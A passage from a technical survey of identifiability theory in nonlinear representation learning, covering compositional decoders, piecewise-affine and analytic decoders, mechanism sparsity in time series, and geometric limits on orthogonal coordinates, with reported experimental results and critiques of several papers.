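*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* by Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) examines whether these restrictions help a model recognise unseen combinations as well as generate them. An encoder trained only on familiar scenes may fail on new ones even if the decoder is correct, and restricting the encoder directly is hard. Brady and colleagues prove that if the number of observed coordinates is at least the cube of the number of sources, the first and second derivatives of a valid encoder at a given point can take almost any values. With ten sources, this applies to any image with at least 1,000 pixel values. The encoder's structure appears only along the surface containing the images, which is unknown for scenes outside the training data. The decoder's restriction refers only to the sources, so it takes the same form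 everywhere.

They therefore use the decoder to correct the encoder in two ways. In replay, they shuffle blocks of codes from different training images, render new scenes with the decoder, and train the encoder to recover the blocks from those scenes. In search, they start from the encoder's output for a new image and adjust the codes by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces that image.

The hardest test used rendered scenes with two animals and a background. The training set had 11,520 images, and the 32,000 test images paired animals with backgrounds they had never appeared with in training. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both animals and the background. Every model was almost perfect on combinations seen in training.

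| Model | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Encoders trained on labels, without a decoder | below 0.01% |
| VAE with the attention penalty, encoder alone | 7.9% |
| VAE with the attention penalty, after replay | 83.4% |
| VAE with a more flexible Transformer decoder, after replay | 78.5% |

The flexible decoder, which had no attention penalty and let different patches of the image exchange information, did almost as well, so the explicit restriction accounts for only about five percentage points. Most of the gain came from replay with a decoder that takes separate blocks as its input. Encoders without a decoder also improved when they started from networks pretrained on large image collections. When the test involved only new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the images, ordinary encoders trained from scratch got between 96 and 99.9 per cent right.

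Brady and colleagues also tested a convolutional decoder that generates the image from one undivided code of the same total size. Before search, it was about as accurate on unseen combinations as the block-based Transformer. After 750 steps of search, the Transformer had improved much more. This suggests that dividing the code into blocks matters more than the exact limit on how the blocks can interact, but the two models also differed in encoder and decoder architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the blocks. Search is also slow, taking about 160 seconds for 750 steps on a batch of 32 images at the reported speed.

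## Piecewise-linear and analytic decoders

Most of the restrictions so far need a penalty or a special architecture. Two theorems instead use properties that ordinary neural networks already have because of their activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied between linear layers. One combines a decoder that has sharp bends with a smooth source distribution, and the other combines a smooth decoder with a source distribution that has a sharp bend.

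The most common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x). Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift). The points where units switch divide source space into regions, each with its own affine map. For example, f(z) = z + max(0, z − 1) has slope 1 below z = 1 and slope 2 above it.

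Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proved that piecewise-affine decoders are identifiable if the sources follow a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions called components. Nobody has to know the number of components or the size of the network, and the sources may be dependent. Stronger assumptions give stronger recovery:

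| Piecewise-affine decoder | Gaussian mixture | What the data determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly injective | Any | The source distribution, up to an affine map |
| Continuous and injective | Any | The decoder as well, up to an affine map |
| Continuous and injective | Sources independent within each component, with different variance ratios between two components | Both, up to order, scale and shift |

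An injective decoder never produces the same observation from two different source vectors. Weak injectivity requires this only on some small patch of the data surface, provided that almost no observation comes from infinitely many source vectors. The function |z| is not even weakly injective. With |z| as the decoder, three equally weighted components with equal variances, centred at −2, −1 and 3, give the same data as components centred at −2, 1 and 3. No affine map turns one set of centres into the other, because the gaps are 1 and 4 in the first set and 3 and 2 in the second.

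### From one region to the whole mixture

The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. In the example above, an observation below 1 equals its source, so the data density there equals the source density. If we knew the density exactly on this interval, we could extend it to the whole line and recover every component, including those centred far outside the interval. If we started instead from the density above 1, where x = 2z − 1, we would recover the same mixture shifted and stretched to twice its width. The two mixtures differ by an affine map, which is the ambiguity in the first row of the table.

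The general proof compares two models near an observation where both decoders are affine and injective. Analytically continuing the shared data density gives a Gaussian mixture in each model's coordinates, and a finite Gaussian mixture has only one set of components. Kivva and colleagues must also show that the second decoder doesn't fold several regions onto the same patch. If it folded k regions there, the density on the patch would be a sum of k transformed copies of the mixture, and its continuation would integrate to k instead of 1, so k must be 1.

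To recover the decoder as well, we align the two source distributions and consider the remaining transition map, which is continuous and piecewise affine and leaves the mixture unchanged. By the same continuation argument, each affine piece must also leave the whole mixture unchanged. If the mixture is a single standard Gaussian, each piece is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Neighbouring pieces agree on their shared boundary, so they are either identical or mirror images. Mirror images would fold space along the boundary, which is impossible because the map is injective. The whole map is therefore a single rotation, possibly with a reflection.

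### Why one Gaussian is not enough

This last rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, and a decoder that undoes the rotation is still piecewise affine. An ordinary VAE prior therefore doesn't solve the factor-rotation problem, although the theorem rules out any ambiguity beyond a rotation.

A second component can fix the axes. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the diagonal covariance matrices of two components, and let M be the matrix of the affine transition map. The other model's covariances, MΣ₁Mᵀ and MΣ₂Mᵀ, must also be diagonal, and so must

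(MΣ₁Mᵀ)(MΣ₂Mᵀ)⁻¹ = M(Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹)M⁻¹

If every source has a different variance ratio between the components, Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ has distinct eigenvalues, so M can only reorder and rescale the sources.

Yang and colleagues used the same condition on variance ratios for volume-preserving decoders, but with an observed class label instead of a hidden component. Their theorem fails for three or more sources because a nonlinear drift can preserve both Gaussians. A piecewise-affine map cannot reproduce that drift, so two components are enough here for any number of sources, even when the component labels are hidden.

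The component may be a combination of several hidden categories, such as the identity of a digit and the style of its handwriting. Kivva and colleagues recover these categories too, under further conditions. One condition, which resembles structural sparsity, requires that the sources depending on one category not be a subset of those depending on another.

### Experiments with mixture priors

In 50 small simulations, Kivva and colleagues searched a grid of parameters for a network with two ReLU units and a mixture of up to three components. The true parameters always gave the highest likelihood, and any ties were between equivalent models.

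Their other experiments compared training runs with each other. They trained VaDE, a VAE with a mixture prior, five times on each of three artificial data sets made of random parallelograms. The mean correlation coefficient between runs averaged 0.83 to 0.91, and rose to 0.99 after they aligned the codes with an affine map. They also trained a related model, MFCVAE, ten times on MNIST with each of several architectures. Its scores were about 0.70 before alignment and 0.86 to 0.94 after. A VAE given the digit labels scored 0.64 to 0.67 before alignment and 0.87 to 0.88 after.

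These results suggest that runs often agree up to an affine map, which fits the weaker theorems. If the stronger theorem had determined the MNIST codes up to order and scale, the scores before alignment should also have been close to 1.

Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern the exact likelihood, whereas VAEs maximise a lower bound on it. They also distinguish the network used to fit the data from the process that generated the data. ReLU networks are worth studying because they are widely used, but their popularity is not evidence that the data-generating process is piecewise affine.

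### Sources with a kink and smooth decoders

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) reverses the two assumptions. The mixing function and its inverse are analytic, and the sources are independent and share a known density with a kink, a point where its slope jumps. The main example is the Laplace density, ½exp(−|s|), whose slope jumps from ½ to −½ at zero. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations are analytic, but ReLU networks are not.

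The proof is especially simple for Laplace sources. Suppose two models fit the data, and let h be the transition map between them. Since h turns independent Laplace sources into independent Laplace sources, the change-of-variables formula gives

|h₁(s)| + … + |hₙ(s)| − |s₁| − … − |sₙ| = log|det J_h(s)|

The right-hand side is analytic, so the left-hand side cannot have creases. But |s₁| has a crease along the whole plane s₁ = 0, which only the terms |hᵢ| can cancel. Each |hᵢ| can crease only where hᵢ = 0, so some hᵢ must be zero on a sizeable part of the plane and, because it is analytic, on all of it. Two of them cannot both be zero there, because their gradients would then be parallel and h would not be invertible.

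So the kink at s₁ = 0 matches the kink of a single recovered source, hᵢ(s) = r(s)s₁, where r is analytic and never zero near that plane. The kinks cancel only if (|r(s)| − 1)|s₁| is analytic, which requires |r| = 1. The recovered source is therefore s₁ or −s₁, and the same argument applies to every other source.

Manring and Huang state that, for general densities with kinks, the only remaining ambiguities are reordering, sign changes and shifts. This is slightly too strong. One of their examples is a positive source whose logarithm has a Laplace distribution. If that distribution is centred at zero, the source and its reciprocal have the same distribution. Taking the reciprocal is analytic for positive numbers, so it is also an ambiguity, though a harmless one because it is an element-wise reparametrisation.

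The theorem needs both assumptions. If the source density is analytic, as it is for Gaussian sources, the rotated-Gaussian map is analytic too and gives a false solution. If the density has a kink, that map is not smooth either, so an analytic decoder cannot contain it exactly. Rescaling the sources is not enough to satisfy the density assumption, because rewriting a Gaussian source as a Laplace one would move the kink into the mixing function, which would then no longer be analytic.

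### Simulations, share prices and faces

Manring and Huang trained normalising flows on simulated mixtures. With five or ten Laplace sources, flows with tanh activations reached mean correlation coefficients of 0.92 to 0.95, while flows with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, reached only 0.07 to 0.26. These low scores suggest that the leaky-ReLU flows trained badly, because even models with unidentifiable Gaussian sources scored 0.4 or more in the next experiment.

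That experiment used tanh flows, 5,000 samples and six source distributions. Each cell gives the scores for two types of mixing function.

| Source density | Kink | 15 sources | 25 sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | Yes | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.92 |
| Mixture of two Laplace densities | Yes | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Gaussian | No | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Gamma | No | 0.51, 0.44 | 0.43, 0.40 |
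| Triangular | Yes | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| Laplace cut off at ±2 | Yes | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.39 |

The theorem covers the last two densities, yet the flows failed to recover their sources. Manring and Huang had predicted this failure because both densities have a bounded range, on which analytic functions can approximate the false solutions arbitrarily closely. Other explanations are possible. The flows for these two densities ended in an extra tanh layer, which the Laplace flows lacked. Truncating the Laplace density also removes its heavy tails. Its kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a Gaussian, falls from 6 to 2.6, which makes the sources harder to separate even when the mixing is nearly linear.

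They also fitted flows to the daily share-price returns of 15 companies from 1999 to 2026, training ten models for each source distribution. The mean correlation coefficient between runs was 0.87 with Laplace sources and 0.52 with Gaussian ones. Piecewise-affine flows with mixture priors, based on the theorem of Kivva and colleagues, scored 0.48. Laplace sources would also fix the axes of a linear model, so the analytic decoder may contribute little to the high correlation between the Laplace runs.

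In a VAE trained on celebrity photographs with a Laplace prior and smooth activations, some of the 128 codes appeared to control head orientation, fringe, skin colour and smile. The true factors are unknown, so Manring and Huang could not measure how well the VAE recovered them. The theorem may not explain this result, because a VAE's independent encoder noise also favours separated codes, as an earlier section explained.

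### Approximating the excluded solutions

Both theorems rule out false solutions using exact properties of the decoder, but flexible networks can approximate functions that lack those properties. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* describes the general problem. Suppose a class of functions is identifiable and can approximate any continuous injective function, but the wider class of all continuous injective functions is not identifiable. Then some decoders in the identifiable class come arbitrarily close to a false solution. With finite data, we may be unable to tell whether the true decoder or one of these approximations produced the observations.

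*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) likewise points out that a class of functions that can approximate the true mixing function can approximate the spurious ones equally well. It therefore leaves the mixing function almost unrestricted. Instead, it assumes that the sources are Gaussian and uses additional data from experiments, including one for each source that changes that source's distribution.

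*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* tests the piecewise-affine case with two standard Gaussian sources and a swirl that leaves their distribution unchanged, like the one that showed volume preservation is not enough for identifiability. A ReLU network cannot reproduce the swirl exactly, so the researchers trained one to match it with a mean squared error below 0.001 and used that network as the true mixing function. They then started a ReLU-based VAE from the true decoder and its inverse, but training moved it away from this solution, towards a plain rotation of the data. The true decoder was identifiable up to a linear map by the theorem of Kivva and colleagues, but the evidence for it was too weak to outweigh the VAE's bias towards simple functions.

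Manring and Huang acknowledge this weakness in both their own theorem and that of Kivva and colleagues. They conclude that a practitioner must know something substantive about the generating function. They exempt sources with an unbounded range, such as Laplace sources, but this exemption does not hold for finite samples.

A counterexample starts from the Laplace density, with |s| replaced by √(s² + 0.0001) to round off the tip while changing almost nothing else. The rounded density is analytic, so a 45-degree rotated-Gaussian map built from it is analytic too. Composing this map with the decoder of a model with two Laplace sources, while keeping the Laplace prior, gives a new model that meets every condition of the theorem but whose sources are mixtures of the true ones. Its data distribution differs slightly from the true one, but even an ideal test on 10,000 observations would tell the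 two apart at most about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The good scores for Laplace sources must therefore depend partly on training reaching simple solutions first.

Length-preserving decoders do not have this problem, because they cannot approximate arbitrary functions. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* measures the distance Θ of a mixing function from a local isometry by averaging how far its Jacobian, and the inverse of the Jacobian, are from a rotation. Choose the most nearly isometric model that fits the data, then apply linear ICA to its codes. For small Θ, the mean correlation coefficient is at least

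1 − CΘ²

where C depends on the sources and the settings of the method but not on the mixing function. Halving the departure from isometry therefore reduces the error bound to a quarter. The theorem assumes independent, non-Gaussian sources, a bounded and connected range, and exact knowledge of the data distribution. Finding the most isometric model is also a difficult optimisation problem. But the theorem tolerates small violations of its main assumption, which neither of the two theorems above does.

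### How many samples?

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, addresses sample size directly, but for a different kind of model. Each observation comes with a label that changes the source distribution, and training is contrastive, meaning that the encoder learns which labels and observations belong together. Jiang's formula for the required number of samples is proportional to

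(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

where d is the number of sources, ε is the permitted shortfall of the mean correlation coefficient from 1, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Δ measures how strongly the labels change the sources. The analysis assumes encoders of limited capacity and relates the training loss to recovery only near the best solution. It therefore does not cover the unlabelled models of Kivva and colleagues or of Manring and Huang.

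Jiang also claims that no method needs fewer samples, up to a constant factor, but the argument fails. Jiang varies the source distribution but keeps the mixing function fixed, so an encoder equal to the inverse of that function would score perfectly in every case without any data.

The experiments do not confirm the predicted effect of sample size either. The error should fall in proportion to n^−0.5, but in the best of 15 training configurations it fell as n^−0.0014, which is almost no change. When training started near the true solution, the error fell from 0.58 with 500 samples to 0.51 with 10,000; at the predicted rate, it would have fallen to about 0.13. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation. He also reports that 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources and Δ = 1, but a different experiment of his with the same three values gives errors between 0.53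 and 0.65.

Nguyen and Fu's error bound comes closer to the unlabelled case, but it shrinks as the number of samples grows only if the decoder's capacity is limited. The bound does not apply to a decoder that can approximate every function.

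## Sparse dependence on actions and on the past

A video, unlike unordered photographs, can show how objects influence each other over time and how some of them respond when a person or a robot acts on them. Usually each object responds to only a few others, and each action changes only a few things. Mechanism sparsity is the assumption that each source depends on few recorded actions and few past sources.

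Mechanism sparsity limits which actions and past sources affect each source. It allows the decoder to be any smooth, invertible map, whereas a sparse Jacobian limits which pixels each source changes. Rotating the observed coordinates destroys the Jacobian's sparsity but does not affect mechanism sparsity. However, the method needs time series or a record of actions.

### Auxiliary variables

Past observations and actions can serve as auxiliary variables, as class labels did in earlier sections. Auxiliary variables change the distribution of the sources but not the mixing function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* gave the general theory in 2018, assuming that the sources are conditionally independent given the auxiliary variable u.

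Let h be the transition map from the learned sources z to the true sources s, and let qᵢ be the log-density of true source i. As with labels, subtracting the log-densities at two values of u cancels the Jacobian determinants. Differentiating with respect to two different learned sources, zⱼ and zₖ, then removes the learned densities, which leaves

Σᵢ (Δqᵢ″ ∂ⱼhᵢ ∂ₖhᵢ + Δqᵢ′ ∂ⱼ∂ₖhᵢ) = 0

where Δ is the change between the two values of u. The equation has the same form as the one for additive decoders. With n sources there are 2n unknowns, namely the products ∂ⱼhᵢ ∂ₖhᵢ and the mixed derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖhᵢ. Each further value of u supplies another equation, which is why the standard theorems need 2n + 1 values. If their effects differ enough, all the unknowns are zero, and each true source depends on only one learned source.

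The argument fails if the sources are Gaussian and u shifts their means but not their variances, because Δqᵢ″ is then zero and the products drop out of the equation. The difference between two log-densities is linear in the sources, so with n + 1 suitable values of u, h must be linear, but it may still mix the sources. This case matters because motion is commonly modelled as a predicted position plus noise of constant variance. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) uses sparsity to remove the remaining linear mixing.

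### A graph over sources and actions

In their model, the observation at time t is xᵗ = f(sᵗ) plus Gaussian noise. Once we fix the past sources and actions, the present sources are independent:

p(sᵗ | past) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢᵗ | parents of i)

The parents of source i are the past sources and actions that directly affect it, and the graph has an edge from each parent to i. The sparsity assumption limits only the number of edges, so every source can still change at every step.

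Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate the model with the horizontal positions of a tree, a robot and a ball. Each position depends on its own past. The robot also depends on the tree, which can block it, and the ball depends on the tree and the robot, since it can bounce off either. That makes six edges between sources. A remote control, whose signals are recorded, affects only the robot.

If the noise is Gaussian with equal variances, we can replace any two positions with their scaled sum and difference, and the new sources will still be independent given the past. But the graph usually becomes denser. For example, if we mix the robot with the ball, both mixtures depend on the tree and on each other, which adds an edge. The last column of the table below shows the case with an added edge from the ball to the robot, as if the robot were chasing the ball.

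| Sources replaced by mixtures | Edges in the original graph | Edges if the robot follows the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 7 |
| Tree and robot | 7 | 9 |
| Tree and ball | 9 | 9 |
| Robot and ball | 7 | 7 |

In the original graph, every mixture adds at least one edge, so the sparsest model that fits the data has the true sources. But if the robot follows the ball, the two have the same parents and the same children (the sources they affect). Mixing them then adds no edges, so we can't distinguish them using the edges between sources.

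### Conditions for full recovery

In general, a true source i can depend on the learned counterpart of another source j only if j has all of i's parents and children and is affected by every action that affects i. The graphical criterion of Lachapelle and colleagues requires that no such pair exist. This criterion holds whenever every source depends on its own past and no two sources influence each other in both directions.

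Actions can satisfy the criterion without any links over time. If three actions affect the sources {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, then for each source, some pair of actions has only that source in common. The same pattern satisfied structural sparsity earlier, with observed coordinates in place of actions.

The 2021 theorem covers Gaussians with fixed variance and similar one-parameter families. Besides the criterion, it needs a learned graph with no more edges than the true one, and dynamics that vary enough in three ways:

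1. The means of the sources, taken over different pasts and actions, must not all lie in one hyperplane. This makes h linear.
2. The derivatives of the means with respect to past sources must take as many linearly independent values as there are edges between sources.
3. The shifts that each action causes must together span every direction in the space of the sources it affects.

The learned sources then equal the true ones up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation. In the Gaussian case, this reparametrisation is only a change of scale and a shift.

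Linear dynamics violate the condition on derivatives because their derivatives are constant. Suppose the mean of each of two sources is 0.5 times its own previous value plus 0.3 times the other's, and an action shifts only the first source. The true graph has five edges. The scaled sum and difference of the sources evolve separately, with factors 0.8 and 0.2, and the action affects both, so a model that uses them has only four edges. Choosing the sparsest graph therefore selects the wrong sources.

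An action that always pushes the robot and the ball by the same amount causes a similar problem. It affects their sum but not their difference, so representing them by their sum and difference removes an edge. The ratio of the two pushes must therefore vary. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic dynamics are complex enough to meet these conditions. That is plausible for collisions, but less so for objects that mostly move freely, because free motion is nearly linear.

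### Learning the sources and the graph together

The method trains a VAE whose prior is a learned model of the dynamics. Its encoder gives a Gaussian distribution q for the codes at each time step, and a neural network predicts each code from its parents in the learned graph G. Training maximises

Σₜ (E[log p(xᵗ | zᵗ)] − E[KL(q(zᵗ | xᵗ) ‖ p(zᵗ | past))]) − α × number of edges

with separate weights α for edges from sources and edges from actions. Since an edge is either present or absent, gradient descent cannot adjust it directly. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore give each edge a probability, sample graphs during training, and adjust the probabilities using a smooth approximation to the sampling.

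*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) replaces the penalty with a limit on the expected number of edges. The limit starts high enough to allow every edge and falls gradually during training, which gives the networks time to adjust before the graph becomes sparse. In a later paper's experiments, this takes the first 150,000 of 300,000 steps. A limit of 20 edges is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of 0.1, but the ideal limit is the true number of edges, which is unknown in practice. Researchers can choose a limit by comparing runs with different random seeds.

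### Partial recovery

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien also drop the graphical criterion. For any true graph, they use the rule of shared parents, children and actions to determine which sources may stay mixed. They call two models consistent if the models differ only by mixing that this rule allows. If the criterion holds, consistency is the same as full recovery.

When the robot follows the ball, consistency separates the tree from the other two objects but allows the robot and the ball to mix. Adding the remote control, which affects only the robot, prevents the robot's true position from depending on the ball's code, so the position has a code of its own. The ball's code may still contain information about the robot, because no action affects the ball alone. A second action that moved only the ball would separate the two completely.

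The horizontal and vertical coordinates of one object usually have the same parents and children. When they do, the theory does not separate the two coordinates from each other, but it can separate them from those of other objects, much like the block identifiability in the previous sections.

In simulations with ten sources, Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien measured how well each true source can be predicted using only the learned sources that consistency allows. On one of their graphs with links over time, this score rose from 0.70 to 1.00 when they limited the number of edges. The mean correlation coefficient remained clearly lower, as the theory predicts when some sources stay mixed.

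### Removing the assumption about distributions

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, extended consistency to dynamics that need not belong to a particular family. They assume smooth densities and sources that can take any real value, whatever the past. If the actions a are continuous, differentiating the log-densities of the two models with respect to the present sources and the actions gives

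∂² log p̂ / ∂z∂a = J_hᵀ · ∂² log p / ∂s∂a

where p̂ is the learned density and p the true one. The determinant of J_h disappears because it does not depend on the actions. Each matrix of second derivatives has a zero wherever its graph has no edge. A transition map that mixes the sources will usually fill in some of those zeros on the left, and the learned graph then needs more edges.

This also avoids the cancellation problem of sparse decoders. We can hold the present sources fixed and vary the past and the actions, so J_h stays the same while the matrix it multiplies changes. If that matrix varies enough, a mixture cannot cancel an influence at every setting. With a sparse decoder, both factors depend on the same source values, so we cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. The structural sparsity theorem therefore has to assume that no cancellation occurs. The variability condition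 here concerns only the true dynamics.

When the only information comes from links over time, J_h appears twice, once for the present sources and once for the past ones. The proof sets the two equal to get a single matrix. Without actions, its variability condition therefore cannot hold, except in trivial cases, if each state depends only on the previous one, so the dynamics must depend on at least two earlier steps. This restriction does not apply to fixed-variance Gaussians because J_h is constant for them, so the 2021 theorem still applies.

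### Interventions with unknown targets

An action can also be the index of an experiment, such as "gene 7 switched off". The edges from that action then point to the sources that the experiment changes, and the method learns these edges from the data. One experiment per source, each changing only that source, is enough to recover all the sources.

Experiments that change several sources at once are harder to use. If the sources do not depend on their past, a single experiment changes the gradient of the log-density in only one direction at each point, which is not enough to span the space of two affected sources. Lachapelle and colleagues describe two remedies. First, if the sources depend on their past, the effect of an experiment can vary with that past. For example, if an experiment switches off the normal motion of two objects, its effect depends on how each would have moved, so different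 pasts supply different directions. Second, one can use groups of experiments known to share the same targets, even if the targets are unknown.

### Results on simulated data

The experiments use 10 sources, 20 observed coordinates and a random neural network as the mixing function. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), which reuses the 2021 data, describes this network as having three hidden layers of 20 leaky-ReLU units. This is a much simpler function than the one that maps a scene to a camera image.

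In one test, Lachapelle and colleagues drew random graphs between ten actions and ten sources, and set the limit on edges to the true number of edges. The second column of the table gives the average number of dependencies between true and learned sources that consistency allows, where 10 would mean full recovery. The scores are mean correlation coefficients.

| Chance of each edge | Dependencies allowed | Score without limit | Score with limit | Edges learned wrongly |
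| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.0 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 20% | 25.8 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 40% | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 60% | 15.8 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 90% | 45.0 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 21% |

A graph of intermediate density works better than the sparsest one. If each edge is present with probability p, an action affects source i but not source j with probability p(1 − p), and the chance that none of the ten actions does so is (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰, which is lowest at p = 0.5. In very sparse graphs, many sources are not affected by any action, and in very dense ones, nearly every action affects both sources of a pair.

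For random graphs over time, where each source always depends on its own past, the limit raised the score from 0.66 to 1.00 when every other edge had a 10 per cent chance of being present, and from 0.63 to 0.99 when the chance was 20 per cent. At 40 per cent, the score with the limit was only 0.82. Consistency still allowed almost no mixing in these graphs, but the method learned 27 per cent of the edges wrongly, so the lower score probably came from difficulty in learning the graph rather than from the theory.

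Other tests violated the variability conditions. With actions, the limit still raised the score from 0.62 to 0.86. iVAE, an earlier VAE that uses the actions as labels, scored 0.61. With links over time, the limit did not improve the score, and two older time-series methods did better. When the actions also changed the variances of the sources, a case that only the 2026 theory covers, the limit raised the score from 0.70 to 0.98.

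### Effects within a single time step

All these theorems assume that sources influence each other only from one time step to the next. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the sampling rate is high enough, because no influence travels faster than light. They acknowledge that slow sampling can violate the assumption.

Even moderately slow sampling can make factors dependent given the last recorded frame. Suppose the robot's position is 0.5 times its last value plus noise, and the ball's is 0.5 times its own last value plus 0.5 times the robot's plus noise, where all the noise is independent with unit variance. If the camera records only every second step, a disturbance to the robot in the missing frame reaches the ball before the next recorded one. Given the last recorded frame, the two positions then have a correlation of 0.18, which approaches 0.27 as the gap between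 frames grows. A model whose factors are independent given the last recorded frame can fit the data exactly if those factors are certain mixtures of the two positions, but not if they are the positions themselves. Slow sampling can also add edges. If the tree affects the robot and the robot affects the ball, skipping a frame makes the tree appear to affect the ball directly.

*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) relaxes the assumption by requiring both delayed and instantaneous links to be sparse. If the dynamics vary enough, it uses neighbouring time steps to recover the latent process up to a Markov equivalence class. Causal graphs in the same class imply the same conditional independences, so some arrows may remain ambiguous. The paper gives further conditions for recovering the graph itself.

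Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow causal links between sources and do not use time. They compare data from several environments, each of which may change any number of sources in unknown ways. If each source is a nonlinear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, they recover the whole causal graph. A source can still mix with any parent that also directly affects all of that source's children. If the tree, robot and ball influenced each other instantaneously, with the same arrows as before, the tree could be recovered unmixed, but the robot's code could contain the tree's position and the ball's code could contain both. One of the theorem's conditions alone would require ten environments for these three sources.

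Another weakness of a fixed graph is that it includes an edge from the robot to the ball even if they touch only once an hour. If there are many objects and any two might collide, the graph is full. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), which aims to recover the hidden parameters of a dynamical system, lets the graph depend on the current state, so that an edge is present only while one thing affects another. It proves that when the parameters' effects are intermittent, these local graphs identify strictly more systems than a fixed graph does. The theory requires the number of parameters to be known, and the experiments use four synthetic domains.

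Applications to real recordings are rarer. Lachapelle and colleagues point to two from 2023 in single-cell biology, where the actions are genetic perturbations. In one, Lopez and colleagues found that models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to unseen interventions. This is evidence that the models make useful predictions, but not that they recover the true factors, which are unknown. Both applications use the version of the model without time, which assumes that the factors are independent once the perturbation is fixed. This is a strong assumption for a cell, where genes regulate one another.

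## Do natural data satisfy these restrictions?

We can test what each restriction implies about the shape of the surface on which the observations lie, but we have to assume the rest. Two noiseless models that fit the same data produce the same surface. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that, if both decoders are smooth and injective with full-rank Jacobians, the models agree on every length, angle and curvature measured along that surface. If a restriction allows only flat surfaces and the data lie on a curved one, the restriction is false for those data.

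The choice of coordinates on the surface is much harder to check. Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet, and the true sources are uniform but follow the swirled grid from the discussion of volume preservation. A length-preserving decoder with a straight grid and independent uniform sources fits these data perfectly. The sources it recovers are wrong, but no measurement of the observations can detect the error.

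### Which surfaces each restriction allows

A length-preserving decoder requires a flat surface, while a conformal decoder requires only a conformally flat one, meaning that angle-preserving coordinates exist near each point. Every two-dimensional surface is conformally flat. In three dimensions, the Cotton tensor must be zero, which restricts how the curvature can change from point to point. In four or more dimensions, the Weyl tensor, the part of the curvature that no local change of scale can remove, must be zero.

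Orthogonal influences must satisfy one equation for each pair of sources, and there is one unknown function per source. With three sources, there are three equations for three functions, and DeTurck and Yang (1984) proved in *Existence of elastic deformations with prescribed principal strains and triply orthogonal systems* that orthogonal coordinates then exist near every point of any smooth surface. With four sources there are six equations for four functions, and with ten sources there are 45 equations for ten functions, so most surfaces should have no orthogonal coordinates at all.

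| Decoder | Two sources | Three sources | Four or more sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-preserving | Flat surfaces | Flat surfaces | Flat surfaces |
| Conformal | Any surface | Cotton tensor zero | Weyl tensor zero |
| Orthogonal influences | Any surface | Any surface | Special surfaces only |
| Volume-preserving | Any surface | Any surface | Any surface |

The table concerns small pieces of surface. A whole surface can cause further trouble, for example if it closes up on itself.

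Gauduchon and Moroianu (2019), in *Non-existence of orthogonal coordinates on the complex and quaternionic projective spaces*, describe a condition that every surface with four or more orthogonal coordinates must meet. If an arrow pointing along the third coordinate is carried around a tiny loop in the directions of the first two, it may come back tilted because the surface is curved, but it must not tilt towards the fourth. The same must hold for any four different coordinates. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that a surface has orthogonal coordinates. The complex projective plane, which has four real dimensions, has perpendicular directions that satisfy the condition at every point, but Gauduchon and Moroianu prove that it has no orthogonal coordinates anywhere. They prove the same for all larger complex projective spaces.

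These spaces arise in the study of shape. *Nested Grassmannians for Dimensionality Reduction with Applications* notes that planar shapes described by marked points form a complex projective space. Four points in the plane have eight coordinates, and ignoring position, size and rotation leaves four dimensions, so the shapes of quadrilaterals form the complex projective plane. Therefore, with the standard distance between shapes, no four factors of a quadrilateral's shape can have orthogonal influences. Distances between pixel images of quadrilaterals are different, so the result does not apply directly to photographs.

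With three sources, the shape of a small piece of surface cannot rule out orthogonality or identify the sources. Johnson (2019) explains in *Kähler manifolds with orthogonal coordinates* that DeTurck and Yang's construction can start from any three perpendicular directions at a point and produce orthogonal coordinates that follow those directions at that point. Only the distribution of the data, or how the coordinates behave over the whole surface, could give a reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

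Assuming independent sources makes more of the model testable. On a flat surface, the length-preserving coordinates are unique up to a rotation and a shift. If no rotation makes these coordinates independent, isometry and independence cannot both hold, even though the data are consistent with isometry alone.

### Measuring curvature

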